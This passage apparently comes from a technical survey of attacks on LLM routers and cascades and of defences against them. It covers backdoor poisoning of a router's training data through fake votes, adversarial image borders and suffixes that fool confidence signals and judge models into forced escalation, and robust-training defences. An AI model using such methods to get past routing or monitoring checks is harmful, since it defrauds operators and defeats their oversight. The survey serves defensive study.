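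The position of the threshold may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues set it at the median score for each set of questions. For the similarity router, the medians on their three ordinary benchmarks were 0.221, 0.224 and 0.229, which suggests that its scores are close together. In their test on mathematics problems, the readable triggers raised this router's average score by only about 0.011, but this moved 79.4% of the cheap model's queries above the threshold. Lin and colleagues measured a much larger average rise for the same type of router, about 0.15, but far fewer queries crossed their threshold. A small rise in scores can therefore be enough to fool a router if many queries score just below the threshold.

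Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) found that small errors in a router's predictions can flip its ranking of the models and lead it to choose badly. Except in the case of poisoned training data, an operator comparing routers would learn more from how far typical queries score below the threshold, and how far a trigger can move those scores, than from which method each router uses.

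### Poisoning the training data

A router learns from records of which model did better on which query. An attacker who can add false records may be able to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The router would learn to give a high score to a phrase the attacker chose, so the attacker wouldn't need to search for one that it already scores highly.

An attacker can corrupt a router's training data through public rating sites. The RouteLLM routers learned partly from votes on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who submits false votes there. They selected the 10% of simple queries on which the powerful model had the least advantage, then added copies that began with a short meaningless phrase and were labeled as needing the powerful model. The original queries stayed in the data with their correct labels. A router trained on this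 mixture can fit it best by learning to call the powerful model whenever the phrase appears.

With the phrase added, the poisoned LLM scorer sent 97.93% of test queries to the powerful model, and the poisoned matrix-factorisation router sent 85.91%. Without poisoning, the phrase had very little effect on the accuracy of either router's decisions, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of that success. On normal queries, the poisoned LLM scorer made 4.79% fewer correct decisions than before, which a careful operator might notice. The matrix-factorisation router made only 0.20% fewer, which would be very hard to spot. Choosing the queries at random instead of picking the easiest ones still gave success rates of 92.18% and 77.50%, but reduced accuracy more.

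The similarity router was almost immune. A three-token phrase never worked, and a 25-token one worked 1.31% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the router's lack of trainable parameters. The false records enter its list of past queries, but a few extra tokens hardly change an embedding, so a query with the phrase still lies close to many genuine records that outvote the false ones. A longer phrase moves the embedding further, which fits the small rise in success. This is the clearest difference between router types in any of these studies.

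The main doubt is whether a real attacker could supply enough false records. Zhang and colleagues count 38,547 questions in the dataset behind this experiment, so poisoning 10% of the simple ones could take up to a few thousand entries. Lin and colleagues edited the data directly rather than submitting votes to a live site. They cite research showing that rankings such as Chatbot Arena's are vulnerable to vote rigging, but changing a model's rank is a different task from planting thousands of copies of one phrase. They tested only the 10% share, so their results don't show the smallest share that would work.

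The numbers could be smaller when a company trains a router on its own traffic. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that an attacker who can submit queries and observe or influence where they go may be able to bias later training. Suppose the support desk retrains its router on customer ratings and gets 200 a day. An attacker who leaves 20 of them supplies a tenth of the data. They could ask easy questions that contain an odd phrase, then rate the cheap model's answers as useless.

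A bad routing decision can also reinforce itself. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a router that keeps sending one kind of query to a model that handles it poorly. Other models rarely get those queries, so later training data contains few examples of them doing better, and the mistake persists. In their account this happens without an attacker, but it could also help a poisoned decision persist after the false ratings stop.

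### Routers in use now

These experiments used GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3, which are far behind the models that operators use at the end of 2026. Their age matters less for the rerouting itself, because the attack acts on the router before either model sees the query. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model changes how much the attacker gains and how much the operator pays, but not the score that an existing router gives to a trigger. The age of the results matters more for the routers, which have also changed since then.

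In 2024 a minority of triggers could redirect all of OpenRouter's traffic. According to its documentation page, *Auto Router*, the service now runs on NotDiamond's technology and chooses a model based on the prompt's complexity, the type of task and what each model can do. NotDiamond was the most resistant of the three services in the 2024 tests, so the old eightfold increase in cost is a poor guide to the present system. But NotDiamond's result is just as old, and it came from a choice between two models rather than from OpenRouter's larger pool.

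A larger pool of models also makes it less certain that a query will reach the model the attacker wants. With two models, any query that crosses the threshold goes to the expensive one. OpenRouter had three models in 2024, and the triggers that worked sent every query to GPT-4o and none to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker might be able to make a query look harder without controlling which model receives it.

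Some services give attackers useful feedback. Like Microsoft's router, OpenRouter names the chosen model in each response, so a user can see whether a trigger worked. In 2024 NotDiamond offered a tool that returned the routing decision without running either model, which let the researchers test triggers at no cost. Route to Rome, an attack presented at the ACL conference in 2026, exploits this kind of visibility. It uses an ensemble of surrogate routers to target routers whose internals are hidden.

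ChatGPT used to automatically send some questions from free users to a stronger reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI ended this in December 2025 for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. A trigger can no longer cause an automatic switch to the stronger model for those users.

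Some newer routers may have a weakness that the 2024 ones lacked. LiteLLM offers a router in which an LLM classifier sorts requests into tiers, with models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra at the top. If the classifier is a general-purpose model working from written instructions, it may also follow instructions in the query. Plain instructions failed in Shafran and colleagues' tests, but that is weak reassurance about such a classifier, because their LLM scorer had been trained only to grade. However, a capable general model might recognise a meaningless string and judge the question itself. The older results don't establish either possibility, so an operator would have to test both.

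Most of the experiments also set the threshold so that about half of normal queries escalated, whereas the support desk escalates 5%. The support desk's threshold is therefore much higher relative to ordinary messages, and a trigger has to raise the score further to reach it. Success rates measured at a 50% escalation rate may overstate an attacker's chances there. The test closest to the support desk's rate was of OpenRouter in 2024, which normally sent 4% of queries to GPT-4o. Most triggers failed, but those that succeeded worked on every query.

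All of these studies also stop at the router's choice of model, or at the quality and cost of that model's answer. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that little research has examined how routing decisions affect the tools that models go on to use, and that a compromised router could steer requests towards models connected to exploitable tools. At the support desk, a customer with a working trigger could reach the refund-issuing model as often as they liked and try a different story each time.

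## Can an attacker make the cheap model look unsure?

An attacker can make the cheap model look unsure, and in the clearest case the attacker did not need to know how the system measured confidence. A cascade is harder to fool than a router, because the trigger has to change how the cheap model responds, not just a score computed from the query. But many cheap models are open, so an attacker can download one and study it. In tests on two open models, adding a patterned border to an image sent nearly every query to the powerful model. The evidence is weaker for cascades whose models the attacker cannot inspect.

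### Measuring doubt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one, and the simplest confidence signals come from those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, a cascade can use the probability of the token that gives the answer, such as the letter B. For a longer reply of N tokens, it can use the geometric mean of all the token probabilities,

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

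which is the inverse of a standard measure called perplexity. A three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has a confidence of about 0.76.

Neither signal needs extra calls, because the model computes the probabilities while it writes. But operators who rent a model often cannot see those probabilities, so the cascade has to rely on repeated sampling, stated confidence or a separate judge model, all of which do need extra calls. *Is Escalation Worth It?* left these methods out of its comparison because it counts the extra calls as part of the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce.

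### What a forced call costs

Every query in a cascade pays for the cheap model and the confidence check, and escalated queries pay for the powerful model as well. If these cost c, g and C, and the escalation rate is r, then

average cost per query = c + g + rC.

Suppose a query costs 1 on the cheap model and 20 on the powerful model, and checking whether to escalate is free. At a 5% escalation rate, a normal query costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 on average. A query that an attacker forces to escalate costs 1 + 20 = 21, which is 10.5 times as much and more than the 20 the operator would have paid to call the powerful model directly. If an attacker forces one query in every twenty to escalate, the average cost over all traffic rises from 2 to 2.95.

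As with routers, the gap widens as the escalation rate falls. At 1%, a normal query costs 1.2 and a forced one costs 21, or 17.5 times as much. The gap also depends on how the system measures uncertainty. If it samples five answers from the cheap model and escalates 5% of queries, a normal query costs 6 and a forced one costs 25. The attacker then multiplies the cost by only about four, but the operator pays three times as much for each normal query as it would without the sampling.

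Under a fixed-fee subscription, the attacker pays none of this. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes an attacker with an ordinary subscription that limits the number of messages rather than the amount of computing. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, and the attack makes them do this at extreme length. An attacker could in principle combine this with forced escalation. If the forced query also made the powerful model write ten times as much as usual, it would cost 201 instead of 21.

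### A border that flattens the predictions

The most effective attack on the cheap model's confidence uses images. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades that answer questions about pictures. The support desk would face the same problem if customers could send photographs of damaged parcels.

The attacker in this study can run the cheap model and read its token probabilities while preparing the attack, but doesn't know which confidence signal the cascade uses or where the threshold is. Targeting one signal would be risky, so Liu and colleagues targeted a confident model's tendency to put most of the probability on one token, which several signals depend on.

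They first recorded the cheap model's normal answers to a set of training images, together with the raw scores z that it gave to every possible token at each step. They then divided those scores by a number T greater than 1, called the temperature, and converted the result back into probabilities:

q = softmax(z / T).

This flattens the distribution but keeps the tokens ranked in the same order. Finally, they adjusted the pixels of a border until the model's predictions on bordered images came as close as possible to the flattened ones. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, averaged over the tokens of the original answers.

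Suppose the model gives four answer options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With T = 3, they become about 0.51, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11. The first option is still the most likely, but every measure of confidence computed from the distribution falls.

| Signal | Normal | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favourite | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Lead over the second option | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Chance that two sampled answers agree | 0.81 | 0.35 |

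If every token in a longer reply behaved this way, inverse perplexity would also fall from 0.90 to 0.51. An operator would gain little by switching between these signals.

The measured drops follow the same pattern. With Google's Gemma 4 E2B as the cheap model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the border cut the average answer-token probability from 0.87 to 0.04 and inverse perplexity from 0.86 to 0.49. The answer-token figure is far lower than in the example, probably because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary instead of four options. Agreement between five sampled replies, measured by the words they share, fell from 0.55 to 0.30. These scores understate the drop because the measure also compares each reply with itself, so it cannot go below 0.20. Without those self-comparisons, average overlap fell from about 44% to 13%.

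A separate judge would be a different target because it reads the finished answer, not the probabilities behind it. Liu and colleagues did not test one.

### Keeping the question answerable

The attack puts the trigger in a border so that the powerful model can still understand the picture. It shrinks the original image and surrounds it with a border 16 pixels wide, on a canvas of 448 by 448 pixels. The border takes up about 14% of the area and covers none of the original content.

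Flattening the predictions also worked better than trying to make them completely uniform. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the threshold of the cascade with Gemma was set to escalate 10% of normal queries. The cascade answered 74.4% of questions correctly without an attack and 89.7% with the flattening border, which is close to the powerful model's own score. With a border trained to push the predictions towards uniformity, it answered 72.7% correctly, slightly worse than with no attack.

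That rise from 74.4% to 89.7% comes from only 117 test images, with 105 correct answers instead of 87. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 6 to 25 percentage points for the gain, so the benefit is clear, though its size is uncertain. At the same escalation rate, accuracy also rose on two larger test sets, from 40.2% to 55.1% on 910 MMMU questions and from 74.8% to 87.3% on 2,017 school science questions from ScienceQA.

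### How reliably the border works

Across the three question sets, the border raised the escalation rate to nearly 100% at most of the thresholds tested, including those meant to escalate very few queries. Blurring the image barely changed the rate, and instructing the model to argue against its first choice raised it only moderately.

An attacker can reuse the same border on new images. Liu and colleagues trained one on MMBench with Qwen3-VL-2B as the cheap model, then put it around images from the other two sets. The system escalated nearly all of them, whether the threshold was set to escalate 10%, 30% or 50% of normal queries. After the initial search, attacking a new image takes almost no further work.

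The attack can also work when the powerful model comes from another family, because the border only has to work on the cheap model. With Gemma as the cheap model and a powerful model from another family, accuracy on MMBench still reached 88.0%. The attacker gained no benefit in one combination, with Qwen as the cheap model on ScienceQA, where accuracy under attack was 87.6% with the other family's powerful model, compared with 88.4% for the cascade without an attack.

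The biggest gap in the evidence is whether an attack prepared on one cheap model works on another. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare the border on a related model if the real one is hidden, but they only tested each border on the model they had trained it on. The near-total escalation therefore applies to an operator who uses a known open model. A company that has privately retrained its cheap model might be safer, but nobody has shown by how much.

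Simple image processing did not bring escalation back to normal, though JPEG compression weakened the effect most. The study did not try cropping the edges, which would remove a border but probably not stop a version of the attack that spreads the changes over the whole image. That version reached 86.3% on MMBench, only a little below the border's score.

### Attacking the cheap model and its judge

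Sun and colleagues attacked text cascades in which a small language model judges the cheap model's answer. Attacking only the cheap model can fail because the judge may detect the wrong answer and escalate to the powerful model. Attacking only the judge can also fail, since the cheap model may still answer correctly.

Sun and colleagues therefore added an eight-token suffix to each query. They chose the first two tokens to make the cheap model's answer wrong and the next two to change the judge's decision, then repeated the pattern. Their search for these tokens uses the internals of both models and the correct answer to the question. Tokens that change the judge's decision might also correct the cheap model's mistake, so they favored ones that leave its answer unchanged. If they found none, they looked for tokens that keep the answer wrong.

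The attack always tries to escalate correct answers, since the powerful model might get them wrong. A setting p between 0 and 1 controls the share of wrong answers it tries to escalate. At p = 0, it tries to make the judge accept every wrong answer, so that the powerful model can't fix any of them. At p = 1, it tries to escalate everything.

The table shows the results of sorting 200 news headlines about gold into four categories. The cheap model was GPT-2, the judge was BERT and the powerful model was Phi-3-medium. Cost is a weighted token count that also reflects model size.

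| Condition | Accuracy | Escalation rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 55% | 13.4 |
| Random suffix | 69.5% | 69% | 16.8 |
| Attack, p = 0 | 23% | 21% | 7.3 |
| Attack, p = 0.6 | 50% | 62% | 18.3 |
| Attack, p = 1 | 63% | 84.5% | 22.5 |
| Powerful model alone, no attack | 76% | 100% | 25.2 |

At p = 0, the attack cuts the operator's bill almost in half and makes the answers far less accurate. At p = 1, it raises the bill by two thirds, but accuracy falls less because the powerful model handles most of the queries.

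A breakdown of the same configuration by component gives slightly different totals. Cascade accuracy fell from 78% to 21% at p = 0, worse than random guessing among four categories. The cheap model's own accuracy fell from 48% to 16%, and the judge's share of correct decisions fell from 86.5% to 18%. The same altered queries reduced the powerful model's accuracy from 76% to 63%. Using only the powerful model would therefore have limited the loss from this attack to 13 points, compared with 57 for the cascade.

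### The largest cost increase

The largest increase in token cost was 148.9%, in a cascade of newer models answering reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD 2.0 benchmark. With p = 1, the escalation rate rose from 42% to 91%. A random suffix, with no optimisation, raised the rate to 77.5% and the cost by 110%. Optimising the suffix added only another 18% to that cost. Almost any strange text apparently led this judge to escalate, so an attacker needs neither skill nor access to the models. On the gold headlines, random text raised the cost by only 25%.

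These percentages would not carry over directly to the support desk. A cascade that already escalates 42% of its queries can escalate at most about 2.4 times as many, which limits how much the bill can rise. A cascade that escalates 5% has room for a much larger increase, but that increase may be harder to achieve, as with routers.

The attack weakens when the models change. Sun and colleagues reused suffixes from the GPT-2 cascade after replacing only the judge, with a similar small model called ALBERT, and accuracy fell from 75% to 52%. With the original judge, it had fallen from 78% to 21%. They also tested suffixes prepared on the old open models against a cascade with xAI's Grok 3 mini as the cheap model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the powerful one. The cascade's accuracy fell from 94% to 74.5%, while the accuracy of Opus alone fell from 94% to 88%.

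That is a serious loss of accuracy for an attacker to cause without seeing either commercial model. But all the tests on commercial models used suffixes made with p = 0, and the cost fell in every case. These tests show that the suffixes can transfer to newer models and cause wrong answers, but they don't show that an attacker can raise the cost of a cascade built from those models. Filters that remove strange suffixes recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the gold headlines.

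### Is a cascade always the weaker system?

Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is less accurate than its powerful model even without an attack. For a system with two models, their argument reduces to a short equation. The powerful model answers the escalated inputs in either case, so those inputs cannot contribute to the difference. What remains is

E(cascade) − E(powerful) = K × (e(cheap) − e(powerful)).

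E is the error rate on all inputs, K is the share of inputs that stays with the cheap model, and e is a model's error rate on that share. If the powerful model makes fewer errors than the cheap one on those inputs, the right-hand side is positive and the cascade has a higher overall error rate than the powerful model alone.

The equation is correct, but the condition does not always hold. On clean headlines, the GPT-2 cascade scored 78%, while the powerful model, Phi-3-medium, scored 76%. GPT-2 answered 45% of the inputs, or 90 headlines. It must have answered four more of these correctly than Phi-3-medium would have, an advantage of about 4.4 points.

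GPT-2 was right on fewer than half of the headlines overall, but the judge kept mainly the answers that looked right. A weak model can beat a stronger one on a subset chosen this way. *Is Escalation Worth It?* allows for this possibility in its analysis, where escalation matters only when exactly one of the two models is right, and does harm when the cheap model is the right one.

A lead of four headlines could be luck. Two other cascades with the same powerful model scored even higher, at 79.5%, but they were tested on the same 200 headlines, so they add little independent evidence. Most of the other cascades that Sun and colleagues tested scored lower than their powerful model alone, which is consistent with the argument. For example, one with Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5-MoE scored 85%, while its powerful model scored 91%. Whether a cascade loses accuracy on normal inputs depends on the models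 and the judge.

The equation shows that the attack does damage in two ways. At p = 0, the suffix raised the share of inputs that stayed with GPT-2 from 45% to about 79%. It also made GPT-2 worse on those inputs, from slightly more accurate than the powerful model to roughly 50 points less accurate.

### When the attacker or operator cannot see the probabilities

Systems that ask the cheap model to state its confidence are open to a simpler attack. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% using only the model's replies. Some of their attacks replaced words in the question with synonyms or added typos. Others added a string of words, found by trial and error and reusable across many questions, to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Customers normally cannot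 edit the system prompt, so rewording the question is the more realistic threat to a support desk. The attacks often changed the model's answer too, but this would matter little to someone trying to reach the powerful model, as long as the question still made sense.

These tests mainly used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are old models. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) report that newer reasoning models tend to be overconfident and to give the same answer every time. To get better confidence estimates, they looked for harmless changes to a question that would make a model's answers vary more, such as adding random characters at the end or drawing one of the words out of keyboard characters. On average across four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the best method reduced the gap between confidence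 and accuracy by 15.8% compared with repeating the question.

A customer could use the same changes to make a message look like a hard case. Biéchy and colleagues did not test a cascade, but a small drop in agreement could cause many more escalations in one. Suppose the support desk samples five answers and escalates if any of them differs. If each sample has a 99% chance of giving the usual answer, all five match about 95% of the time, so about 5% of messages escalate. If that chance drops to 90%, about 41% of messages escalate.

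With a separate judge, escalation no longer depends directly on the cheap model's probabilities, but an attacker may be able to fool the judge too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) discusses judge models that accept empty symbols or nonsense as correct answers. In a cascade, that error would keep a bad answer from escalating. Customers write only the question, so an attacker would first have to get the cheap model to produce an empty or nonsensical answer.

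The best measurements of how much a separate judge helps come from image models. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made small pixel changes to images that altered a model's confidence but left its answers identical. They lowered confidence on correct answers and raised it on wrong ones, so the same method can force or suppress escalation. The confidence signals normally ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, but after the attack the typical signal did so no more than 9% of the time. This attack requires knowing which answers are correct, but an attacker who only wants to force escalation can lower confidence on every answer.

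A monitor that checks for flattened predictions would not reliably catch this. The attack on one signal, read from the model's internal state, kept 62% of its effect when the researchers required the model's token probabilities to stay close to normal.

A separate model then received the question, image and answer and judged whether the answer was correct. How well this check resisted attack depended on the attacker's access to the judging model.

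| Attacker's access to the judge | How often the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|
| No attack | 66% |
| None; attack aimed at the answering model | 57% |
| Can query the judge and see its score | 48% |
| Full access to the judge's internals | 29% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so this judge was fairly weak even before the attack. Hiding the judge from the attacker helped, but an attacker who could see its scores made it perform slightly worse than random guessing.

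Unlike the reusable border, these changes must be computed separately for each image and do not transfer well between models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see only whether the judge accepted or rejected an answer. Against the most resistant judge, that attacker typically needed 132 queries to reverse a first decision. At the support desk, the attacker would have to send well over a hundred nearly identical photographs of the same parcel.

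## Can a deferral rule be trained to resist manipulation?

Training can make a deferral rule much harder to manipulate, but so far only in small systems that handle images or tables of numbers, and only against small changes to the input. The usual method trains a model to keep giving correct answers on manipulated inputs, which gives limited protection against an attacker who only wants to lower the model's confidence. Researchers first measured this weakness in networks with a built-in rule for when to stop computing.

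### Networks that stop early

An early-exit network works like a cascade inside a single model. Small classifiers sit at several points along its layers, and the network stops at the first one that is confident enough. This saves computation because easy images exit after a few layers, while hard ones go through all of them. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested whether an attacker could eliminate this saving. They measured each network's efficacy, a score that is close to 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none do.

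The DeepSloth attack changes each pixel by at most 3% of its range, until every exit gives all the classes nearly equal probability and none is confident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut one network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01. Across the networks tested, it removed 90% to 100% of the efficacy.

Those results are for an attacker who has full access to the network and computes a new change for every image. Reusable changes did much less damage. The loss was 5% to 45% according to the paper's introduction, but the detailed results give 3% to 21% for a single change applied to every image and 8% to 50% for one made for a particular class, such as birds.

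Attacks prepared on a different network also had some effect. Hong and colleagues trained a surrogate network on different photographs, with 100 classes instead of ten, and perturbations prepared on it reduced the target's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63.

Another test used a network split between a small device and a cloud server, much as the support desk divides its work between two models. The device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server, but under attack it sent 96%. A low escalation rate therefore gives little protection against an attacker with full access. The average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds per image, and the attacker needed about 2 milliseconds to compute each perturbation.

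### Being right without being confident

The standard defence, adversarial training, trains a network on attacked examples with their correct labels. Those examples usually come from attacks designed to cause wrong answers, which don't slow an early-exit network down. One such attack cut a network's accuracy from 87% to 1%. The network was confident in its wrong answers and stopped sooner, so its efficacy, which is higher when inputs exit earlier, rose from 0.52 to 0.82.

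Hong and colleagues trained versions of one network on different kinds of attacked images and then tested them with DeepSloth.

| Attacked images used in training | Efficacy, no attack | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 13% |
| Wrong-answer attacks | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% | 70% |
| DeepSloth at the exits | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 67% |
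| Both at the exits | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 70% |

The network trained on wrong-answer attacks kept nearly all its accuracy under DeepSloth but lost almost half its efficacy. It only has to rank the correct label first to be right, but it has to put that label far ahead to stop early. For example, if it sees a dog, gives "dog" 40% and splits the rest among nine other classes, it has the right answer but would probably continue to the next exit.

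Training against wrong answers may even lower the network's confidence. The usual training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network trained on many misleading images can reduce its loss by spreading its probability more evenly across the possible answers. This would explain why efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.61 even without an attack.

Training the exits on DeepSloth images helped more, but left the network weaker against some attacks that cause wrong answers. All the defended versions also lost 16 or 17 points of accuracy on normal images.

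### Learning to defer

A more direct approach is to train the deferral decision. In learning to defer, a rule assigns each input to a main model or one of several experts, which can be other models or people. In the two-stage version, the main model and the experts are already trained and stay fixed while the rule learns. The rule uses the input but not the main model's answer, so in practice it works like a router.

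Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, made the first study of attacks on such rules. The rule r gives every option a score and picks the highest. Its loss on an input is the cost of the option it picks:

cost of the main model = its error

cost of expert j = the expert's error + βⱼ.

The consultation cost βⱼ is the penalty for asking expert j, measured in errors. If the support desk sets β = 0.04 for its powerful model, the best rule escalates a message when doing so lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 4 percentage points. Suppose the cheap model has a 20% chance of getting a message wrong and the powerful model has a 5% chance. The expected loss is 0.20 for keeping the message and 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 for escalating it, so the best rule escalates.

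This loss jumps whenever the rule changes its choice, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. With one expert and the most common surrogate, it is

c(expert) × (−log P(keep)) + c(main) × (−log P(defer)),

where c is an option's cost and P comes from turning the rule's scores into probabilities. If the cheap model is wrong and the powerful model is right, the weights are 0.04 and 1, which pushes the rule strongly towards escalating. If both are right, they are 0.04 and 0, a gentle push towards keeping the message.

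### Two attacks on the rule

In both attacks, Montreuil and colleagues let the attacker see the rule's internals and make small changes to the input. For photographs, each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

The untargeted attack changes the input to maximize the rule's surrogate loss, which tends to send each input to an option that handles it badly. The targeted attack changes the input so that one chosen option scores highest. An attacker might choose an expert known to be weak, or one that earns a fee for each query and shares the money with the attacker. Targeting an expert is forced escalation, and targeting the main model is suppressed escalation.

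The paper assumes that the attack affects only the rule, not the answers from the main model and the experts. At the support desk, every model receives the same altered message, so an attack could also make the answers worse.

### Training against the attacks

The defence, called SARD, adds a penalty to the surrogate loss. For each training input and each option, the program searches for the permitted change to the input that most alters the gaps between that option's score and the others. The penalty grows with how much the gaps change. The rule therefore learns both to choose well on each training input and to keep its scores steady around it.

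The paper also proves a consistency guarantee for a closely related loss. Suppose the main model's error is within ε₀ of the best possible, and the rule's training loss is within ε₁ of its minimum. If the main model and the rule can represent any function, the worst-case deferral loss is then within

ε₀ + 0.69 ε₁

of the best achievable. With ε₀ = 0.02 and ε₁ = 0.05, that is about 0.055.

The guarantee means that minimising this training loss also leads towards the best worst-case loss, but that loss may still be high, and any particular input may still be open to attack. Neural network training may also not get close to the minimum of the training loss. SARD itself minimises a smoother loss, which is never smaller than the one in the theorem. Reaching the minimum of the smoother loss doesn't ensure that the theorem's loss is at its minimum.

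### How well it worked

Montreuil and colleagues tested SARD on three tasks. The first was sorting CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories, with three simulated experts. The experts covered 58, 47 and 5 categories, and each was right 94% of the time on its own categories and guessed on the rest. The second task was predicting California house prices, with each expert trained on one part of the state. The third was finding objects in Pascal VOC images, with one expert trained on pictures of animals and the other on pictures of vehicles.

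The table compares SARD with standard training. Higher numbers are better, except for house prices, where the number is an average error.

| Task | Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Main model targeted | Expert targeted (worst result) | Main model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 61.1% | 13.4% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 61.0% |
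| House prices | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| House prices | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Pascal VOC | Standard | 44.4 | 9.7 | 39.5 | 17.4 | 39.5 |
| Pascal VOC | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |

With standard training, the targeted attacks on images seem to have almost always sent the image to the expert the attacker chose. When the attacker targeted the first two CIFAR-100 experts, the system scored 54.4% and 45.4%, close to the 53.9% and 45.1% those experts score alone. Targeting the weakest expert, which scores 5.8% alone, brought the system down to 13.4%. With SARD, accuracy stayed between 62.1% and 64.8% whichever expert the attacker chose.

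The last column provides a stricter test, because an operator could always use the main model alone. On CIFAR-100, when there is no attack, the standard rule gains 11.8 points over the main model, and SARD gains only 6. Under the untargeted attack, SARD falls 11.2 points below the main model, so an operator who expected constant attacks would do better without the experts. On house prices, SARD beats the main model even under attack.

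On Pascal VOC, SARD under attack scored about the same as the main model alone. The rule probably falls back on the main model when an attacker alters the image, which would defeat forced escalation but not suppression. When the attacker targeted the main model, SARD scored 39.5, the same as the standard rule and the main model. The attack seems to have kept nearly every image from the experts despite the robust training. This evidence is indirect because the paper reports scores, not how many images each option received.

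In all three tests, the main model was better overall than any of the experts and the consultation cost was zero, so sending an input to the wrong place could reduce accuracy but not waste money. At the support desk, by contrast, the powerful model is usually better, so forced escalation would mostly raise the bill. SARD's loss can include the consultation cost, but these results don't show how well the method would limit spending.

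### Training the model and the rule together

In one-stage learning to defer, a system learns its predictions and its deferral decisions together, so an attacker can disturb both at once. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, extended the attacks and the defence to this case. On CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack reduced the standard system's accuracy from 82.7% to 27.5%, and the robustly trained system's from 75.6% to 52.0%. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, robust training sacrificed less accuracy without an attack and preserved more under attack. The standard system fell from 83.4% to 30.8% and the robust one from 81.8% to 71.1%.

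The study also tested two tasks that involve predicting numbers. On community crime data, robust training raised the error without an attack from 9.96 to 12.09. Under a targeted attack, the robust system's error was 19.67 and the standard system's was 56.74. On insurance data, the robust system's error stayed at about 7.4 under both attacks, while the standard system's rose from 7.02 to as much as 11.61.

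This training takes a lot of compute because it searches for a separate attack on every possible outcome. With A outcomes and T search steps, one pass over the data takes 1 + A × T times as much compute as normal. The CIFAR-10 system has 13 outcomes, since it can name one of ten classes or call one of three experts, so a ten-step search would make each pass take 131 times as much compute. That may be practical for the small networks in these tests, but it would be much harder for a router built on a language model with billions of parameters.

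The evidence for these defences comes from one research group. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026), a summary of the doctoral work behind the defences, lists routing individual tokens within language models as ongoing work.

### Attackers who write the input

The guarantees and the tests cover only changes below a fixed size. That limit makes sense when an attacker has to hide changes to a photograph from the people who will see it, but not when a customer writes the whole message and can put any string in front of it.

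It doesn't even cover every attack on images. Liu and colleagues lowered a cheap model's confidence with a border whose pixels can take any value. That freedom may be one reason a single border could be reused so successfully, while DeepSloth's reusable changes had only a modest effect.

Researchers can limit changes to text by allowing only certain word substitutions. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues did this in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023), which adapts the DeepSloth idea to early-exit language models. Their attack replaces words with near-synonyms and keeps the sentence similar to the original. In the worst case, efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.05.

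Adversarial training did not solve the problem. On two tasks, the undefended networks had efficacies of 0.24 and 0.37, but the trained ones had only 0.04 even without an attack. Attacks could not slow them much because they rarely stopped early. When Coalson and colleagues made the networks stop more readily, efficacy was no higher than 0.13 in three of four cases. In the fourth it reached 0.65, but accuracy was only 53% on a task with two possible answers. These were small models from before 2020, and the training was simpler than SARD, so a better method might work on text.

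Even a perfect defence against word substitutions would not stop a simpler attack. Robust training is based on the assumption that an altered input should get the same decision as the original. A fraudster can instead write a complicated complaint that really is too hard for the cheap model, and a good deferral rule should escalate it.

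## Can an attacker cause the failure that calls the model in?

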